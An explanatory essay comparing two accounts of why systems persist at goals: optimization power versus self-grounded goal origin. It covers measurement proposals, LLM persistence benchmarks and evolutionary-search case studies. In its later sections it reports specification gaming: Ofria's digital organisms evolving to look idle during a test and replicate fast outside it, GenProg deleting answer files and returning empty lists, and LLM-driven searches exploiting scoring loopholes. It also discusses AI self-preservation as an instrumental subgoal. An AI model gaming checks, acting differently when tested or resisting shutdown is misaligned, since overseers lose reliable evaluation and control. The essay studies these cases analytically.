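# Does stubborn goal pursuit come from optimization power or from where the goal came from?

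## Two explanations of why a system keeps trying

Some organisms and machines are much harder than others to stop from pursuing a goal. Philosophers of biology and AI researchers explain the difference in two ways. One explanation is that persistence depends on where the goal came from, because an organism has to keep itself alive and a machine does not, so only the organism has anything at stake. The other is that persistence depends on ability, because a system that can search through many possible actions and plan ahead will get around most obstacles, wherever its goal came from.

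A bacterium swimming towards sugar must feed or die, and nobody gave it that need. But it can only swim, sense whether the sugar concentration is rising, and turn at random when it isn't. If a barrier blocks its path, it cannot plan a detour that first leads away from the sugar, so it will get round only by a lucky series of turns. A chess program, by contrast, needs nothing and isn't harmed by losing. Programmers gave it the goal of winning. Yet when an opponent blocks one attack, the program finds another, and it checkmates almost any human player whatever the defence.

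### What tenacity is

Tenacity is the degree to which a system keeps reaching, or trying to reach, the same outcome despite obstacles. It is a property of behaviour, so an observer can test for it by setting up obstacles and watching. A system is tenacious only against some range of obstacles. The chess program keeps trying to win whatever legal move its opponent makes, but it does nothing if someone sweeps the pieces off the table, because it searches only board positions.

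How long a system keeps trying to reach a goal doesn't always match how good it is at reaching it. A fly at a windowpane may try for hours without getting out, while a navigation app finds a way round a closed road in a second. A need might explain why the fly keeps trying, but not whether it will escape.

Tenacity is different from feeling determined. A climber can feel determined and still turn back at the first storm, while a chess program never eases off, though few people would say it feels determined. Tenacity is also different from resisting a change to one's goal. The navigation app persists through every road closure but accepts a new destination at once, whereas a person may refuse for decades to give up the goal of writing a novel and write nothing. People discussing AI often confuse tenacity with resistance to goal change because a machine with both traits would be especially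 hard to control, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

### Goals that come from staying alive

A self-grounded goal, which philosophers also call an intrinsic purpose, arises from a system's need to keep itself in existence. The idea is central to enactivism, the view that mind and purpose arise from the self-maintaining activity of living bodies.

The simplest example is a cell. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe how the membrane keeps the cell's catalysts together. Without it, they would drift apart, and the reactions they catalyze would slow down or stop. Those reactions in turn supply the components that repair the membrane. A system's continual production of its own parts and boundary is called autopoiesis.

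Enactivists add a second condition, precariousness, which means that the system's parts would decay if its own activity stopped sustaining them. An unplugged air conditioner stops regulating the temperature, but its parts stay intact and it will work again next summer. By contrast, a cell soon falls apart if its metabolism stops for good. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, a living system is always running down and has to keep replacing what it loses, so it needs energy, matter and interaction with its environment.

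Self-production alone distinguishes living cells from dead ones, but it cannot describe a cell that is alive and deteriorating. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own viability. An adaptive cell detects whether its condition is improving or deteriorating and acts before it reaches those limits. The cell's own continued existence then sets the standard by which food is good for it and poison is bad.

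There is some evidence that this need affects behaviour. Di Paolo and Thompson report that whether bacteria follow a chemical gradient often depends on their metabolism, although researchers assumed for decades that bacteria follow it whether hungry or fed. In some species, bacteria are not attracted to a chemical they cannot metabolise, even if it excites their sensors just as a nutrient does. Blocking the metabolism of one nutrient ends the pursuit of that nutrient alone, and the presence of another usable food can end the pursuit of every attractant that researchers tested. So metabolism does steer the bacteria, partly by making them give up a pursuit.

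A derived goal, by contrast, is one that a system has because a designer, a user or a training process set it or selected for it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's example of a wooden bed. The wood can burn or rot by its own nature, but the purpose of being slept on comes from the people who make and use the bed. Fourie places AI systems in the same class as the bed, however complex their internal workings.

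*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) separates an organism's intrinsic purpose, which concerns what it is doing now to hold itself together, from Darwin's explanation of how organisms come to look designed. Even a cell that came together by pure chance would have to feed to survive. On this view, the bacterium's goals are not derived just because natural selection built its swimming machinery.

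The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) as both cause and effect of itself, with parts that produce one another and exist for the sake of the whole. Kant thought that human minds have to view organisms this way, but he left open whether organisms really have purposes. In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that they do. He held that an organism exists only through what it does, and that we know purpose at first hand from our own wish to go on living. At about the same time, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed autopoiesis as a theory of the cell. Weber and Varela combined the philosophical and biological work and concluded that natural purposes are real, and Di Paolo's adaptivity followed three years later. The paper *Living systems* accepts the biology but rejects this conclusion,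 taking autopoietic theory to be strictly naturalistic, with no goals or purposes in nature at all.

### The two theses

According to the origin thesis, systems pursue self-grounded goals more stubbornly than derived ones or, in a stronger version, truly pursue only self-grounded goals.

The power thesis holds that a system's tenacity comes from search, planning and the options open to it, and that the origin of its goal has no independent effect. Search means generating candidate actions or designs and keeping those that score better. Search and planning are the main sources of optimization power, the capacity to bring about outcomes that rank high on some ordering and would be rare by chance. Checkmating a grandmaster is one example, since random moves would almost never achieve it. Some advocates go further and treat success at long, hard tasks as itself a kind of wanting.

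Because it includes the words "of its own", the power thesis implies that two systems that match in search, planning and options will be equally tenacious, even if only one of them is alive.

People defend the origin thesis in three strengths, and an argument for one often gets used as if it supported another.

The strongest version of the origin explanation is that a self-grounded goal is *necessary* for tenacity. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, comes closest to this view, holding that organisms set their own goals while an algorithm only ever acts on behalf of someone else. But Jaeger also grants that algorithms can have purposes and can outdo people at particular tasks, so his claim is more about agency than persistence. If the necessity version is a claim about behaviour, a single counterexample refutes it, and the chess program is one. A defender can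 reply that the program doesn't *truly* pursue checkmate. That may be right, but then the thesis is about which systems deserve the word "pursue" and can't be used to predict what a machine will do.

A weaker version is that origin adds to tenacity, so that machines may be persistent, but a system with its own existence at stake will be more persistent. This version is much harder to dismiss. Testing it would require two systems with equal search ability, only one of which has its own existence at stake. Comparing a bacterium with a chess program wouldn't test it, because they differ in nearly everything.

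The weakest version is that origin *shapes* tenacity indirectly. A system's needs affect which obstacles it has learned to deal with, what it searches for and, above all, when it stops. A stopping rule is whatever makes a system stop trying, whether that is success, satiation, a competing need, a spent budget or an instruction. The fed bacterium stops because it is sated. A supporter of the power thesis can accept all of this, as long as the same stopping rule has the same effect in a machine without needs. Computer models by Matthew Egbert and colleagues, which Di Paolo and Thompson describe, provide a little evidence that it does. In these models, a simulated metabolism adjusts a simulated bacterium's movement. They reproduced the pursuit of usable food and the loss of interest when food was abundant. Di Paolo and Thompson say that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous,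 so a program with nothing at stake showed the same pattern of trying and giving up.

Shaping can also make a system less persistent. Di Paolo expects that a machine that really had to maintain itself would put its own existence ahead of its user's tasks, so it might be quicker to drop them.

One can fully accept the distinction between natural and imposed ends and still side with the power thesis about behaviour. Fourie does something like this using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, on which reaching an end requires certain conditions, whether nature or a maker fixed the end. For example, a house needs bricks and beams, and a bed has to be stable and roughly level. By the same reasoning, if training rewards long-range planning and the machine then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become a necessary step even though no designer listed it as a goal. This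 argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it doesn't show that the necessary means will be supplied. The machine still has to be good enough at searching to find them, which depends on its optimization power.

### Where the theses disagree

Crossing the origin of the goal with the strength of search gives four cases.

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-grounded goal** | *A bacterium swimming towards food.* Origin thesis: tenacious, because its life depends on feeding. Power thesis: easily stopped by any barrier outside its few responses. | *A hungry person looking for food.* Origin thesis: very tenacious, because of the hunger. Power thesis: very tenacious, because of the ingenuity. |
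| **Derived goal** | *A thermostat holding a room at 20 °C.* Origin thesis: not tenacious, because nothing is at stake for it. Power thesis: not tenacious, because it has one response. | *A chess program playing for checkmate.* Origin thesis: no true tenacity, or less than a living player of equal skill would show. Power thesis: very tenacious within the game. |

These predictions come from the two stronger versions of the origin thesis. The shaping version gives no general prediction for a cell, because the outcome depends on the stopping rule that comes with the need.

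The hungry person and the thermostat cannot show which thesis is right, because both theses fit both cases. Most everyday cases are like these. The animals that are good at getting round obstacles also have needs, and for most of history machines had neither needs nor much ability to search. People have therefore seen few cases that could contradict the impression that persistence belongs to living things.

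The bacterium and the chess program are more informative. Both favour the power thesis if tenacity means reaching the goal, but the evidence is less clear if it means continuing to try. The bacterium keeps swimming until it is fed or dead, as the origin thesis predicts. But a thermostat in a room with an open window will also run the heating for as long as the electricity lasts, though it has no needs of its own and does almost no search. Endless trying seems to require very little beyond the absence of anything that makes the system stop. This is a problem for both theses and a reason to examine stopping rules separately from search.

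### Why it matters for AI risk

A long-standing argument about AI risk relies on the power thesis. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so nobody has to build in a will to live. Enactivists reply that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal and has to come first. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear machines developing a will to live and resisting shutdown, unless we tell them to. That exception is large, because people give machines goals all the time, and the power thesis is about what capable machines do with goals that someone else gave them.

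In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also questions why an intelligent machine would try to accumulate all the world's resources to achieve a goal, when a person fetching a cup of coffee does not. She doubts whether intelligence works through relentless subgoals at all, and this objection would apply equally to a machine with self-grounded goals. She also warns that a system with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

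The risks to watch for depend on which explanation is right. If self-grounded goals are necessary, stubborn machines will require something like artificial life. Jaeger expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory, and he wants public debate to concentrate on the narrow tools that exist now. If the power thesis is right, the risk grows with ordinary improvements in planning and search, and an everyday instruction is enough to supply the goal. The remedy would then be to limit what a system can do and how far ahead it plans, and Fourie suggests shorter planning horizons for this reason. If origin matters mainly by shaping when a system stops, engineers who give machines needs of their own would also change when those machines stop. The machines would perhaps become less persistent at their users' tasks and more persistent about their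 own upkeep.

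## How to measure optimization power and tenacity separately

To test whether optimization power explains tenacity, an observer needs a separate measure of each. Either could be measured by putting an obstacle in the system's way and checking whether it still reaches its goal. If the observer uses this test for both, the two results will match perfectly because they are the same measurement, so the match won't show whether optimization power explains tenacity.

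### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

The usual starting point is a formula by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and some way of counting them. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, then divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The fraction is the chance of doing as well by picking an outcome at random. For anything as intricate as a working car it is absurdly small, so Yudkowsky takes the negative base-2 logarithm, which turns it into a manageable number of bits:

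optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimization power. Achieving the best outcome would have counted as 3 bits, and the worst as 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

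The formula needs a ranking, but the score is the same whether the ranking came from a biological need, an engineer or a training process. In that respect, the measure doesn't favour either thesis.

Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead compares the result with a default, which is what would probably have happened if the system had done nothing or taken some standard action. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of doing at least this well. Achieving the second-best outcome scores 1 bit if the default probability of getting one of the top two was 1 in 2, and 6 bits if it was 1 in 64. For an action with uncertain results, the score is the average number of bits over its possible outcomes.

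A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second best of three outcomes should arguably count as more optimization when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is only slightly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two measures that use utilities, which are numerical values assigned to outcomes, and finds neither satisfactory. The first measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome, so the score depends on how bad the worst outcome is even if it has no chance of happening. The second, based on an idea of John Wentworth's, converts utilities directly into bits. But utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of them would double the score without changing any choices.

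When measuring optimization, the default is harder to specify than the values. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that working out the right default is basically the whole problem. The reader also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first earns vastly more bits for the same effort. Years earlier, readers of Yudkowsky's essay had complained that his formula doesn't account for how many attempts a system needed.

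These complaints show that bits measure tenacity poorly, though they may still measure results well. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in a million scores 20 bits without any search. To distinguish luck from tenacity, an evaluator has to run the system again and put obstacles in its way.

### Pushing a system off course

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. He calls the set of starting states the system's basin of attraction.

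One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller, since that expression is zero when x² is 2. Each adjustment is proportional to the expression's slope at the current guess. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, the guess goes from 1 to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414.

Suppose someone pauses the program midway and changes the guess to 2. The next adjustment takes it to 1.2, and then it climbs to 1.414 as before, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after tampering like this. But if the new guess is 3, where the slope is much steeper, the program overshoots to −1.2 and settles on −1.414, the other square root of 2. An observer can find the limit of the program's tenacity by trying different guesses.

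*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test for language models. The researchers planted a false start in half-written code and checked whether the model could still complete the task. For example, if the task was to count the words beginning with a vowel, the planted code might measure the length of a word instead. When models of the size they tested had to continue without first reasoning in writing, they didn't reliably work round the false start, although they often picked up the next step of the task on the following line.

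Flint suggests measuring a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. He also considers whether a tiny change can give the system a new target that it pursues just as robustly. Changing a few bits of a robot's memory is enough to make it carry a vase to a different spot, but making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require rewriting the genes in all its cells.

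Still, the tree recovers from damage better than the robot does. A tree cut down to the stump grows a new trunk, and Flint knew of no machine that could recover from comparable damage. The robot can cope if someone moves the vase, but a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it. A self-maintaining system may well be more tenacious when the obstacle is an injury to itself, and the origin thesis looks most plausible for obstacles of this kind.

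One objection to Flint's definition is that a ball in a bowl satisfies it, since the ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns if someone nudges it. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A small barrier stops the ball, whereas a capable robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Yudkowsky excludes the ball, because he thinks it is worth describing a system as an optimizer only when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. We can predict the ball's whole path, so calling the bottom its target adds nothing. With a strong chess program, we can predict the win but not the moves. The drawback is that this test depends on what the observer knows, so a chess program could stop counting as an optimizer once somebody understood it well enough.

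A more serious objection is that the result depends on how one describes the system's possible states. A program that sets a million unused variables to zero at every step looks like a powerful optimizer, because it turns an enormous range of starting states into a single one. If the description leaves out those variables, the program no longer looks like an optimizer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

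A comparison between the two systems is enough to address the dispute about origin. An experimenter can fix the goal, the description of states and the list of obstacles before the test begins, and use the same ones for both systems. The choice of obstacles can still bias the result, because a list of injuries would favour the tree and a list of clever chess moves would favour the chess program. But critics can see that choice and challenge it.

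### Is the power thesis true by definition?

Robustness in Flint's sense, the ability to get round obstacles, is almost the same as tenacity. If we also use it to measure optimization power, the claim that powerful systems are tenacious becomes almost true by definition. Nate Soares (2023) concedes in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that his own version of the power thesis seems almost tautological to him. A tautology can't help anyone predict which machines will be hard to stop.

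Measuring power by its inputs, before the system meets any of the test obstacles, keeps it separate from tenacity. One input is the search budget, the number of candidate plans the system can consider in the time allowed. Another is how accurately its world model predicts the results of its actions. A third is the range of actions open to it. For a chess program, these would be the number of positions it examines per move, how well its evaluations match the eventual results of games, and the legal moves. If the power thesis is right, systems with more of these inputs will be more tenacious. That prediction could fail, since a system with a huge search budget might still drop its goal at the first setback.

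*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports a first attempt at this kind of prediction. The researchers used scores on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability to predict how AI agents would do on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. One adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other tests at more than 0.8. Measuring the predictor and the outcome separately avoids circularity. But newer models tend to be better at most things, which could by itself explain the high correlations. The study also used persistence as a predictor, whereas testing the power thesis requires predicting persistence.

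### Measuring persistence apart from skill

The cleanest attempt to keep ability and effort apart comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

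In one task, a language model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test the model on measuring alone and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 18 cm and the model's own towers average 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its measuring skill.

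Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The researchers also devised a direct test of persistence. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up.

In a similar test for people, which Everitt and colleagues mention, psychologists ask participants to rearrange letters into words, but some sets of letters can't form any word. Success on those sets is impossible, so participants differ only in how long they keep trying. This would work for machines as well, but language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a long run of attempts may be a malfunction rather than tenacity.

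*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes each step so easy that skill should hardly matter. Agents have to find a set number of items in a software repository, and a hidden checker counts the valid ones. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, completed many of the tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the target was 100.

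Agents can fail because they lose track of what they have done, even when they are kept from giving up. Cai and colleagues also tested a controller, a program that runs the agent and can override it, that refused to let agents finish early. In a second set of tasks, made up of small edits and checks, agents completed none, whether they were under this controller or free to stop. The agents made to continue wasted their steps repeating work they had already done. A controller that also tracked the remaining items raised success to between 25% and 50%.

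Another problem with this benchmark is that it counts asking the user a question as premature stopping. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) distinguishes goal persistence from independent operation, the degree to which a system proceeds without seeking clarification. That distinction seems right, because an agent that asks for help when it gets stuck and then carries on is no less tenacious than one that guesses.

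Trying for longer can even make the results worse. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill nets and must decide when to abandon one goal for a better one. GPT-5 chose as well as people did after a switch, but it stuck with its current goal more strongly than they did and filled fewer nets on average. An experiment on tenacity therefore has to record both how often the system succeeds when success is possible and how many attempts it makes when it isn't.

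### A model of blocked routes

A simple model shows how much of a system's tenacity its search ability could explain. Suppose obstacles block each route to a goal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A system that can find n routes tries them in turn until one works. It fails only if all n are blocked, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The system succeeds 10% of the time with one route, 65% with ten, and 99.5% with fifty. To most observers, the fifty-route system would seem unstoppable and the one-route system feeble, although both try everything they can. They differ in the inputs to power. A larger search budget finds more routes, and a wider range of actions makes more of them usable.

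A good world model also matters because real obstacles are rarely independent. Suppose a system has fifty routes across a river, and half the time a single obstacle, such as a collapsed bridge, blocks all of them. The rest of the time, each route independently has an 80% chance of being blocked. Any one route is still blocked 90% of the time, but the system now succeeds only about half the time. To do better, it would have to find routes that don't depend on the bridge, which requires understanding why the earlier ones failed.

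Goal origin doesn't appear in the formula, but that isn't evidence for the power thesis. The model is built on the assumptions that the system holds its target fixed and that it doesn't stop while it has routes left to try, and a defender of the origin thesis would dispute both. The table shows what happens to the independent-routes version when the second assumption fails.

| Routes the system can find | Tries every route | 10% chance of giving up after each failure | Always gives up after three failures |
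|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 27% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 53% | 27% |

Even a modest tendency to give up cancels most of the benefit of search. With a 10% chance of quitting after each failure, the fifty-route system does worse than a ten-route system that never quits, and even with unlimited routes it would succeed only 53% of the time. Switching to another target has the same effect as quitting. If having its own existence at stake kept a system from doing either, origin would make a large difference, especially for powerful systems, since the one-route system has nothing left to try after its first failure.

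*Agon* (2026), a paper about an automated research system, makes nearly the same claim about language models. It contrasts a cat, which will try to open a locked food container for twenty days running, with a language model that abandons a line of research after one negative result. Since the model understands the problem and the cat doesn't, the paper concludes that the model lacks motivation. It doesn't support this conclusion with a controlled test, and the same passage contains a rival explanation. Human researchers know from experience, which the model lacks, that first experiments usually fail and that the most likely cause is a bug. Even a strongly motivated system will drop an idea if it takes one failure as proof that the idea is hopeless.

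*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) provides some evidence for the rival explanation. In one of its tests, 15% of the agents' actions failed at random. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated the failed action in 71.8% of cases, while GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, never did. The paper suggests that smaller models abandon correct ideas because they can't tell a random glitch from a real mistake. If so, what looks like weak motivation is partly a weak world model, and the quality of the world model is part of optimization power. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the quality of the world model on its own.

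### The experiment that would separate them

A decisive test would vary optimization power and the goal's origin one at a time. Varying power is fairly easy: a researcher could give a single system with a single goal enough search to find 1, 10 or 50 routes, and keep everything else the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a suitable setting, a grid on which researchers varied the size and the density of obstacles and compared a language-model agent with the best possible route-finder.

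The second half holds power fixed and varies where the goal came from. Two robots get the same planner, world model, actions and time limit, and both have to reach the same place, one because its parts will decay otherwise and the other because an engineer typed in the location. The experimenter runs this comparison twice, first letting each robot stop when it naturally would and then imposing the same stopping rule on both.

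| Explanation | Effect of more search | Effect of a self-grounded goal at equal search |
|---|---|---|
| A self-grounded goal is necessary | None for the robot with the derived goal | Large |
| Origin adds to tenacity | More tenacity | More tenacity, even with the same stopping rule |
| Power thesis | More tenacity | None once the stopping rules match |

If the robots differ only while each has its own stopping rule, that would support the version on which origin merely shapes tenacity.

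The blocked-routes model can also help set the test's difficulty. With fifty routes, both robots would succeed almost every time, hiding any contribution from origin. Ten routes would leave room for a difference. Even then, the experimenter would need about 330 runs per robot for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Some runs should have every route blocked, so that the experimenter can count attempts as well as successes.

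Everitt and colleagues come closest to this design, since they measure a system's abilities separately from how fully it uses them. But every goal in their tests came from a prompt, so the tests can't show what effect a different origin would have.

Changing where the goal comes from is the hard part. Writing "your parts are decaying" into a robot's program only gives it another variable to track. Enactivists would want a robot that actually falls apart unless its own activity renews it. Experimenters could not permanently match its planning to the other robot's, because the parts that do the planning would also be decaying.

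## Evolutionary algorithms: getting round obstacles without wanting anything

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that looks for good solutions by copying candidates with random changes and keeping the copies that score best. It has no body to maintain and, in its basic form, no model of the world and no ability to plan. If tenacity required a self-grounded goal, an evolutionary algorithm should be easy to block. Researchers have tried to block quite a few, usually because the algorithm was spoiling an experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. In several of them, a researcher rules out an unwanted solution and the algorithm soon finds another.

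### How the loop works

Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, set out the usual steps. The program begins with a population of random candidates. To evolve a way of walking for a robot, it might begin with 1,000 random sets of instructions for moving the legs. Then it goes round a loop:

1. *Score.* It runs each candidate in a simulator and measures how far the robot walks before falling. The scoring rule is the fitness function.
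2. *Select.* It picks parents, favouring candidates with high scores.
3. *Copy.* It copies the parents' instructions, often mixing those of two parents.
4. *Vary.* It makes a few random changes to the copies.
5. *Repeat.* The copies become the new population, and the program scores them in turn.

The loop ends when a candidate reaches a target score or after a set number of rounds. It has no rule for stopping after failures, so it resembles the system in the blocked-routes model that tries every route it can find.

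A single good candidate can take over quickly. Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 leaves twice as many copies as the others, and its copies do the same. Its descendants make up about half the population after 10 rounds and 99% after 17.

### Why the loop finds loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well, even if the designer had something else in mind. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is a quick way to move.

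Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and random changes are much more likely to produce a simple solution. Suppose any particular useful change turns up in one copy out of 1,000. A trick that needs only one such change will appear about as often, but a proper solution that needs three at once will appear in about one copy out of a billion. The proper solution has a better chance if partial progress also raises the score, because the loop can then accumulate the changes one at a time.

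### Ofria's organisms

The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Nobody wrote a fitness function for them. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. In Ofria's system, an organism could copy itself faster by performing certain computing tasks. But he wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and for that he needed copying speeds to stay the same.

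Ofria therefore made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant on its own in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then, to his confusion, began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked dead during the test but still copied themselves quickly outside it.

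Ofria then randomised the test inputs to match those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication speeds kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster than its ancestors. The system tested only new mutants, so its exact copies faced no further test.

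The method that finally worked was to track copying speeds along each line of descent and, during the experiment, delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

No organism had to understand the test for this to happen. Ofria meant the test to remove fast organisms, but it removed only those that were fast during the test. Mutants that happened to be idle then and fast later survived and multiplied, so the test made this trait more common. The last fix stopped this because an organism could no longer gain by being slow in one place and fast in another.

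The case is also unusual because nobody gave the organisms the goal of copying themselves faster. Faster copying spread through competition, much as it would in nature. Enactivists still wouldn't call the goal self-grounded, since the organisms don't maintain themselves. Computer memory preserves them, and they were unharmed each time Ofria's system paused.

### Changed measures and broken machines

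Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that didn't move at all. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without any real jump.

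GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When the task was to repair a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and every other candidate then got perfect scores. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs after changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

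Most of these fixes are not quite the kind of obstacle that tests tenacity. When Krcah changed the measure, he gave the search a new goal, and the search switched to it at once, as a navigation app does when given a new destination. Ofria's case is better evidence because he left the advantage of fast copying in place and blocked the ways of getting it.

Damage to a machine is an even clearer example of an obstacle. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controllers still reached them by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The goal stayed the same, and when one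 way of reaching it was blocked, evolution found another after a longer search. The power thesis predicts this, though it is only one case.

### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They asked for surprises, so researchers had no reason to send in runs where a single patch stopped the exploit. The collection shows that an evolving population can get round obstacles, but not how often this happens. Ordinary papers don't show this either, because they tend to report only the final successful experiment and leave out the earlier exploits.

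The experimenters also usually managed to stop the unwanted behaviour. Ofria needed three attempts, and Sims got creatures that walked and swam after he repaired his simulator. Players built walls to teach evolved game characters to walk round them. The characters learned to wiggle up the walls instead, and programmers stopped this by fixing the bug that made it possible.

One experiment in the collection does include a success rate, though its task was difficult rather than blocked. Richard Lenski and colleagues tested whether digital organisms would evolve the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the most complex function available to them. About half the populations evolved it. In several of those, the line of descent passed through harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness, before a later mutation completed the function. Like the bacterium swimming towards sugar,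 these populations couldn't plan a detour, but some took one because a few low-scoring organisms survived long enough to reproduce.

### Counts from searches driven by language models

Some recent evolutionary systems use a language model instead of a random process to write the changes. These systems keep detailed logs, so researchers can count how often exploits occur.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs on five tasks. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. The best-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. With one of the three search methods, however, the winning programs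 in all forty runs scheduled every transaction.

Evolutionary search may exploit loopholes more often when a stronger model proposes the changes. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had two models evolve programs that fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. The best human answer is 2.634. Without a filter for exploits, the stronger model's searches reported totals above ten billion. In runs with a filter, it flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs under one set-up and 7.8% under another, but none of the weaker model's. The weaker model wrote only about 100 programs per run, but even at the lower rate, about eight of those would have been flagged. Both models had the same goal, so the difference fits the power thesis. But the evidence comes from a single task with two runs per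 set-up, and the weaker model did all the flagging, even for its own programs.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports the closest recent parallel to Ofria's experience. Language models store information about the text they have read in a memory called the KV cache, and the researchers wanted rules for discarding most of it with little loss of accuracy. Two of four runs scored 95.6, almost exactly the score with nothing discarded, because the winning rules had lost a short piece of code and were keeping everything. With that code restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

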